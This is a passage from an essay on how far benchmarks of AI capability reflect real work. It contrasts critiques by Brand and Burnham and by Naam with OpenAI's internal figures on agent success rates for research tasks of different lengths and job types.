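In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests made from realistic office and freelance work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect higher-scoring AI to be more useful, but they do not think high scores would mean that AI could take over whole occupations, because the tasks are well defined and come with nearly everything a worker needs, whereas in a real job someone has to find out what the task is.

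In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the stronger claim that popular forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He mainly criticizes METR's graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work, he argues that real tasks are messier, that AI can complete only much shorter ones, and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing. He blames the need for automatic marking, which leads test designers to choose tasks with a clear right answer.

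The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him on how capable the models were. In October, the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, far below the near-perfect ARC scores of the same period. But in March the figures had been 23 and 13 percent, so success on real work at least doubled in the seven months in which ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100. The benchmark correctly indicated that the models were improving quickly, but its score would have badly misled anyone who took it as the share of work the models could do.

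An overall score is least helpful for deciding which jobs to hand over to AI agents, because their success rate can vary widely from job to job. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them, and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.
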